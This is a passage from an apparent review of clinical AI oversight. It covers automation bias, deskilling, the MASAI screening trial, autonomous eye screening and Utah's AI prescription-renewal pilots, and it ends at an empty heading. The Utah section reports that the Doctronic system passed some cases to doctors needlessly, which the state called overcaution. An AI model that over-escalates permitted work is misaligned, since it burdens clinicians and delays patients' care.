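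Explanations might still save the dermatologist time if he could glance at the highlighted areas and re-examine only the images where they looked wrong. Ferrario and Loi could answer that the glance is itself a check, and that he would need to know how many wrong outputs come with a sensible-looking explanation before he could safely skip the rest. An explanation that made errors easier to find would also give him a reason to check more, because each check would be more useful.

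Explanations can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together and help clinicians justify their decisions. Ferrario and Loi largely agree, since they think explanations may give patients reason to trust the doctor and the AI as a pair. Clinicians may not want a full account of how a system works. According to research that Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite, they often prefer information that bears on the decision, such as how confident the system is and which features of the case mattered.

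### Deferring to a more accurate source

If the record shows that a system is better than the doctor, she may have a duty to follow it. Mainz and Hatherley both quote Bjerring and Busch's statement of this duty. Bjerring and Busch argue that a general practitioner who can't interpret a brain scan should accept the opinion of a specialist who can, and they think the same holds for an AI system that outperforms the specialist.

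They say this duty holds only when other things are equal, so a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care, for instance, might override it. They also assume that future systems will be superior, and don't claim to have shown it. In one study they cite, a program correctly distinguished radiation damage from returning brain tumours in 12 of 15 cases, while two neuroradiologists did so in 7 and 8. Fifteen cases are too few to establish that the program is generally better.

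Even a well-established average accuracy does not show whether the doctor or the system is right about a particular patient. Suppose a doctor and a system each classify 1,000 X-rays as healthy or infected. The system gets 50 wrong and the doctor gets 100 wrong.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 870 | 80 |
| System wrong | 30 | 20 |

The doctor and the system disagree about 110 images, and the system is right about 80 of them. If she knows nothing else, she should always defer to it, which leaves 50 errors in total. But suppose she has further evidence in 20 of these disagreements, such as the patient's struggle to breathe, and is right in 15 of them. If she overrules the system only in those 20 cases, the total falls to 40. If she instead overrules it in 20 cases merely because she feels sure, and is right in 5, the total rises to 60. A duty to defer in every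 case would therefore be too strict, but London's warning about overconfidence means that a doctor needs evidence that her objections are usually right.

Doctors often have information that the system lacks. Bjerring and Busch report a study in which a system for recommending eye disease referrals had an error rate of 5.5 percent, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 percent for the two best specialists. The gap between the system and the clinicians narrowed considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes, as they normally would. A reviewer of Bjerring and Busch's paper suggested that a junior doctor, who may have less information, might have a stronger duty to defer than an experienced one. They reply that future systems will have more information than even the experts. If they are right, doctors' extra information will become a weaker reason for overruling the system,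 but it still applies to a program that receives only the X-ray.

The more accurate source may also differ between groups of patients. The system in an earlier example misread 2 percent of all X-rays but 11 percent of children's. A doctor who misreads 4 percent of all X-rays and 5 percent of children's should normally defer to the system for adults but not for children. The hospital therefore needs error rates for each group, for both its doctors and the system. If it has treated too few children to calculate these, its doctors do not know which source is more accurate for children, and the duty that Bjerring and Busch describe does not yet apply.

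## How well clinicians check AI outputs

Hospitals that require a doctor to review an AI system's outputs assume that the doctor will notice errors. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality agency, warns that people do not always review AI outputs effectively or consistently. A doctor who catches few errors and overturns many correct outputs can do more harm by checking the outputs than by accepting them. Experiments now give rough figures for how often doctors catch errors and how often they overturn correct outputs.

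### Radiologists who receive wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea to aviation studies. He considers *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) the source of the clearest estimate of this bias in medicine. In that study, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

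| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the two reported rates to 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists corrected only about a fifth of the wrong ones. In the earlier example of the decision rule, that was too few to make checking worthwhile even when 5 percent of outputs were wrong. Very experienced radiologists corrected nearly half, but every group also departed from about a fifth of the right suggestions. Accepting every suggestion from the fictitious product would have given the correct rating for 70 percent of the images. Most of these radiologists did worse than that, and the very experienced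 ones did only slightly better.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice. Three in ten suggestions were wrong, a rate Sánchez considers far higher than in systems that hospitals use, and no patient depended on the readings. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from wrong suggestions misleading them and how much from right ones helping them. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can also lead to the same treatment, so some of the mistakes would not have changed a patient's care.

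In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with an AI system and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 without the AI to 14 with it. For very experienced readers, the number was 19 both times. Experience seems to have protected them fully from the AI's false marks here and only partly in Dratsch's experiment, though 30 readings per group are too few to show how much it helps in general.

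An AI can also mislead doctors when it marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, it supports the earlier objection to relying on vigilance alone.

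### Doctors who receive flawed advice from chatbots

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently, and their wrong answers may sound as confident as their right ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

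Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on a scale covering the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps. Those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so the gap on those three was presumably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap may have been larger still for those who read the flawed advice.

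Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it shows only that this AI course did not prevent the harm, not that such courses are useless. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the flawed advice may only have deprived physicians of useful help, without making them perform worse than usual. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without it.

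Doctors may be no better at resisting bad advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. But doctors usually ask a colleague only when they are in doubt, while an algorithm, as Hanhart and Zohar note, produces output on every case. The tendency to follow bad advice can therefore do harm far more often when the advice comes from an AI.

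*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to confirm. Consistent with this, the radiologists Lebovitz studied seldom questioned an AI's reading of a single hand X-ray.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial with real patients. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling whether a physician's note came from a consultation that used a chatbot called PreA. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. However, the notes would also have looked alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with the physicians, or if they ignored it. The result does not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians would have caught.

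### Whether doctors lose the skill that checking needs

A doctor needs much the same skill to catch an AI's mistakes as to do the task without it. That skill may decline if she uses it less. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

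Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. Sánchez reports the main figures. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall was still associated with AI exposure after adjustment for other factors.

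The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", which surprised them because each participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, called the study the first to offer real-world data that might indicate such a loss of skill. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

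Osmani's caution is justified because the researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI. Sánchez mentions seasonal changes, other trends over time and differences between patients as possible explanations for the fall in detection rates. The researchers also found a larger fall in centres that had started with higher rates, but this is weak evidence for a loss of skill, since a centre that happened to do unusually well in the first three months would tend to fall back anyway. Such luck alone would not explain the fall in the overall average.

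Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no deskilling in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

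| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they used it, but neither they nor the experienced endoscopists performed significantly differently in the last phase than in the first. Of the six experienced endoscopists, three did worse after the AI was removed and three did better.

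Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they performed colonoscopies without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. AI might therefore give endoscopists a habit of looking less carefully that disappears when they stop using it. A study by Troya and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on.

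If so, the Norwegian result offers limited reassurance to a hospital that wants doctors to check its AI, because the hospital needs their skill while the system is in use, not after it is removed. The Polish study is closer to that situation, though its design is weaker.

The Norwegian study also does not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced endoscopists, the results are compatible with a fall of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp. The inexperienced endoscopists had about 17 months more experience on average in the last phase than in the first, and they might have improved more without AI. Several of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The study excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so a decline in finding those could have gone unnoticed.

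Other research suggests that AI may help people learn. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and the endoscopists who already found the most adenomas improved faster. Pedersen and colleagues add that the endoscopists might have improved anyway over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but they studied only six endoscopists. A loss of skill is therefore possible but not established, and it may depend on whether clinicians use AI to learn what to look for or rely on it instead of looking themselves.

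### When adding a doctor lowers accuracy

Checking AI outputs can be worthwhile even if doctors miss many errors, as long as the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone. A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, made many people doubt that they do. The trial gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that GPT-4 did not save the physicians a significant amount of time either.

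The physicians had access to a model that outperformed them but gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. The trial measured none of these, so it does not show how much accuracy they lost by overruling correct answers. The model was also given all the relevant facts in writing, whereas a doctor at the bedside has to find out which facts matter.

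More recent trials have had somewhat better results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' work on patient care tasks, and other studies that suggest larger gains when doctors receive training or when the AI is part of a collaborative procedure. In the copilot study itself, an AI offered suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. The paper concludes that an AI's clinical value may depend on how its outputs enter the doctor's reasoning as well as on how good the outputs are, but it too reports signs of overreliance.

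In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in a JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that doctors who correct an AI will often make its results worse. They rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the meta-analysis found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but led to worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

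One would expect this if people cannot tell when the AI is wrong, like the doctor in the earlier example who added errors by overruling a better system because she felt sure. Emanuel and his co-authors also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of the studies found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. Clinicians may therefore both follow wrong suggestions and reject right ones, as Dratsch's radiologists did.

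The evidence that AI is better than doctors is not solid enough to show that clinicians may stop monitoring it. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 percent of 302 of those cases. In another, Microsoft's system was right about four times as often as physicians who were not allowed to consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Physicians can normally ask a colleague, so this result is weak evidence of how they would compare at work. In a randomised trial of patients with diabetes who managed their own insulin, those who used a voice-based AI to adjust their doses reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted them.

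Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and that a few studies still find that physicians match or outperform AI, including in cases with unusual features. Two of the co-authors also have commercial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to want independent trials before acting on the argument, though they do not refute it.

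Even if an AI is better on average, the meta-analysis does not show that every kind of check lowers accuracy. A doctor who reviews only the most doubtful outputs has fewer chances to overrule correct ones. Accuracy scores also count all errors equally. A doctor who introduced two harmless errors for each fatal one she corrected would lower accuracy but still help patients.

Whether doctors benefit from AI also depends on the task. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, cited by Sánchez, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, and in another of 1,058 patients, it raised the share from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. Pedersen and colleagues note that studies of everyday practice have found smaller benefits or none. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in colonoscopy because it points to a particular spot, which the doctor can inspect with little effort.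 Checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis oneself. No trial has tested this explanation, but it would account for how little Goh's physicians gained.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The largest trial to change how much checking doctors do was in breast screening. Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, and in many programmes two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists had the AI's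 output to help them decide.

Sánchez reports the results for 105,934 women.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. If workload means the number of readings, each mammogram had about 1.12 readings on average instead of two, so roughly 12 in 100 had a second reader.

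Interval cancers are those found after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some are cancers that the readers overlooked, so a rise would have suggested that single reading was unsafe. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers concluded that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse than double reading, but they could not conclude that it prevented interval cancers.

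It is also unclear how much the women benefited from having the additional cancers found. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and argues that this suggests a benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Sánchez stresses that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have needed treatment.

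MASAI does not show that AI can screen mammograms without people, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. For most women, it compared one human reader with two. The hospitals reduced case-by-case checking but did not end it, since a radiologist still read every image, including those with the lowest scores.

Norwegian data suggest why the remaining reader may matter. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* is a retrospective study of how two versions of the same software scored cancers found at screening. The older version, which MASAI used, gave 87.1 percent of them a score of 10. If radiologists had read only the mammograms with that score, the programme would have missed the other 12.9 percent. The newer version gave 93.5 percent a score of 10, which would halve the number missed. A programme could also lower the threshold and leave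 unread only the mammograms with very low scores, but MASAI did not test that.

Radiologists did well with AI in MASAI and badly in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. These results are compatible, because a reader who corrects few wrong suggestions can still benefit from an AI that rarely makes them. In the experiment, 30 percent of the tested suggestions were wrong, whereas the Swedish readers in MASAI used an established product on ordinary screening images. They may have been just as prone to automation bias, but with fewer chances for it to cause harm. MASAI measured the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI, so its results don't show how many of the AI's errors the single reader caught.

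### Dropping the check or repairing it

Emanuel and his co-authors, who expect AI to be ready to work alone in some medical tasks by 2030, argue that human checks should be given up because they are weak. That conclusion follows only if the AI is more accurate than doctors with the patients it will actually serve, and doctors cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong. Both conditions may hold for some tasks. If doctors looking at a single image correct a fifth of a system's rare errors but change as many correct readings to wrong ones as Dratsch's radiologists did, a hospital that requires them to check harms its patients.

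The American Medical Association opposes ending clinicians' checks on AI outputs. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency department. He may be right about what patients want, but patients who want a doctor presumably also want the doctor to improve their outcomes, so if doctors' checks make outcomes worse, patients need doctors for something other than checking.

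These experiments tested particular ways of checking, and others may work better. In the 2025 chatbot trial, the physicians had no indication of which recommendations needed a closer look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

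The result shows that doctors can use AI better when something directs their attention to doubtful outputs. But the traffic light was itself an AI's judgement, so the physicians may have deferred to it instead of to ChatGPT. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes an error of its own, models trained on similar material might make the same one and show a green light.

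Another remedy is to have doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result. If the AI gave a high enough risk score, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had marked it. The researchers found this arrangement superior to conventional reading. However, it saves no labour during the first readings, so hospitals that buy AI to relieve a shortage of radiologists may prefer MASAI's arrangement, in which the readers had the AI's help from the start.

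Some proposed remedies have less support. In the RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said hospitals might show users the AI's confidence, teach them how it reasons and make sure they feel accountable for their decisions. But confidence scores are not always informative, as noted earlier, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase users' trust in wrong recommendations.

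General advice to think carefully may not help either. Hanhart and Zohar cite a decade of research in which courses on cognitive biases and critical thinking did not consistently improve diagnostic accuracy. One exercise that did help was listing which features of a case support the leading diagnosis and which count against it. They think it works because it makes doctors use specific knowledge of the case. For AI, the corresponding knowledge would be where a particular system tends to fail and whether the current patient resembles those cases. Unlike a reminder to stay alert, this knowledge gives a radiologist a reason to recheck a particular image, though she also needs time to do so.

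Hospitals could protect doctors' skills by having them do part of their work without AI. Sánchez proposes auditing their unaided performance and recording how often they disagree with the system, though he says nobody has yet shown that these measures are good indicators of safety. If the Polish result reflects a real habit of looking less carefully, occasional sessions without AI may not be enough, because the endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they still performed many colonoscopies without it. Hospitals would have to test how much unaided practice is needed to prevent a decline.

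Emanuel and his co-authors cite loss of skill as a reason to remove the doctor, but it is also a reason not to rush. A hospital that stops having doctors check the AI's output will probably speed up that loss, and may have no doctors who can take over if the system later fails. It would need skilled readers even if the system kept working. Hanhart and Zohar point out that the "correct" answers used to train and validate diagnostic systems are themselves expert judgements. If radiologists get worse at reading images by themselves, the hospital will have a worse standard for measuring its AI.

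## Monitoring the system instead of each output

In the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Some clinics let an AI system act on individual patients without a doctor checking the output, while people monitor its performance over many cases. Whether this is safe depends on which patients and tasks the clinics exclude, which cases the system passes to a person, how thoroughly the clinics tested it first, and what they measure afterwards.

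### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, so people with diabetes should have their eyes examined regularly, but many don't. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic test for this damage during an ordinary visit. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the program's result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months.

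Before the FDA authorised the program in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre used more extensive photographs and a second kind of scan to establish which patients had more than mild disease. The program detected 87.2 percent of those who did and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not, above the minimum targets of 85 and 82.5 percent set in advance. The independent reading centre was an important safeguard because Abràmoff founded the company that makes the program.

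Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At these rates, the program would miss about 13 of those 100 and refer about 84 patients who don't have the disease. About 1 in 65 patients with a negative result would have the disease. Retinopathy usually worsens slowly, so the next test may catch a missed case in time if the patient comes back.

The authorisation excluded patients for whom a missed case would be more likely or more dangerous. Clinics were not to use the program on pregnant women, people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, or anyone who had already had laser treatment or injections in the eye. The program also rejects photographs that are too poor to analyse. In the trial, it gave a result for 96 percent of patients. A clinic can send patients who don't get a result to a specialist.

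Once clinics use the program, its false positives are easier to detect than its missed cases. A patient with a positive result sees a specialist, who will discover if the result was wrong. A patient with a negative result goes home, and if she has the disease, nobody finds out until a later examination. A clinic that learned only from its specialists' reports could therefore count unnecessary referrals but not missed cases. It would have to send a specialist some of the negative photographs as well.

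The FDA has since authorised similar programs from other companies, but use has been modest. In an analysis of American insurance data, Wu and colleagues found about 15,000 claims for this kind of test up to mid-2023, in a country where tens of millions of people have diabetes. The benefit may be largest for patients who would otherwise have no examination. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues offered one group an AI test at their diabetes clinic, with no clinician checking the AI's result, and referred the other group to a specialist in the usual way. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of the second.

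### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the law does not normally let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. This leaves the state as the main outside monitor.

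The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes the procedure. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system compares this information with Surescripts, a database of prescription records, and asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system can authorise one for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment or change an existing one, and it may renew only about 190 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances. It must pass a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the answers suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

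The contract phases out case-by-case checking. In October 2026, Utah approved another pilot with the same structure, in which Nolla Health's app prescribes eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes that pilot's stages.

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
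| A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A doctor reviews a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

The middle stage suits renewals fairly well, because a doctor who spots a mistake soon after the prescription goes out can still tell the patient to stop taking the drug. It would be much less suitable for a decision to operate.

The first stage includes too few patients to rule out rare but dangerous errors. If reviewers find no dangerous error in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). After 1,250 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.24 percent. Such limits may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but they are harder to accept for blood thinners.

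In May, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations. In the others, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Of the cases the system passed to a doctor, the doctors thought 69 percent needed a doctor's review. So out of 100 requests, the system recommended about 72 renewals, including about 2 that neither doctor approved. It passed the other 28 to a doctor, including about 9 that the doctors thought didn't need review.

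According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. The adjusted system would differ from the one the reviewers tested, so the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply to it.

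The agreement rate is also limited because the doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review, and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's kidney disease, the doctor might not learn of it and might agree with the AI on a dangerous renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains how this could happen. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full medical record also contains blood tests, new diagnoses and notes that a hospital has stopped a drug. The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record or accept a free video appointment, without requiring either. A strict requirement could shut out people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah's adults by one estimate.

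The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after the launch, records no serious safety incidents. It also says that outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, and that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The published results therefore cover only recommendations that a doctor checked, and cannot show how safe the AI would be without those checks. They do not support Oskowitz's claim, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

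### The dispute over the pilot

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions with other drugs, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board's call, and the American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

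The state refused the demand for immediate suspension. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. This is a good answer to the demand, but it does not address whether the state should later let doctors stop approving every renewal.

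That depends partly on how good the ordinary check is. The state's *Policy Memorandum* says that doctors often work through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills using the pharmacy's own records. If so, the AI would often replace a weaker check than the one the board describes. The *Policy Memorandum* also notes that this comparison is limited, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know her, and because recent test results matter most in long-term illness.

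The list of drugs also needed changes. The memorandum says the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring recent laboratory results to renew two drugs on the list: apixaban, a blood thinner, and chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs. These problems support the board's demand for earlier consultation, because clinicians could have raised them before the launch.

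TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after it is adopted, without the same scrutiny as before. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it hopes to add drugs, including some injectable ones, once the system has proved safe. A good record with blood-pressure tablets would be weak evidence that the system could handle insulin safely, so the staged reviews would have to start again for each substantially different group of drugs.

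The newer pilots suggest that the state has learned from the dispute. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor exercises, which also begin with clinicians reviewing the AI's work. In both, the companies need the regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight.

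### How accuracy can fall without anyone noticing

Performance drift is a change in a system's accuracy after deployment. It can happen when a hospital buys new scanners, starts treating younger patients or changes how its staff record symptoms, or when a manufacturer updates the software. The update to the program used in MASAI was an improvement, but a system could miss more cases after an update if the hospital kept its old cut-off.

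Drift is easy to miss because the outputs look the same. A program that classifies images from an unfamiliar scanner still returns "healthy" or "infected", often with a high confidence score. The correct diagnosis may come months later, appear only in another hospital's records, or never be established. If doctors accept the system's readings, their recorded diagnoses will repeat its errors, so a hospital that compares the two may see excellent agreement while accuracy falls.

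A change in the number of alerts can be an early sign that a system has become less accurate. A study of 24 American hospitals found that daily alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose by 43 percent when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, even though the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the committee in charge of clinical AI at the University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020. Counting alerts requires no diagnoses, but a change in the count does not prove that accuracy has fallen, since more patients may really be ill. The method would also fail if a system began to miss some patients and wrongly flag an equal number of others.

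### What happened with the sepsis model

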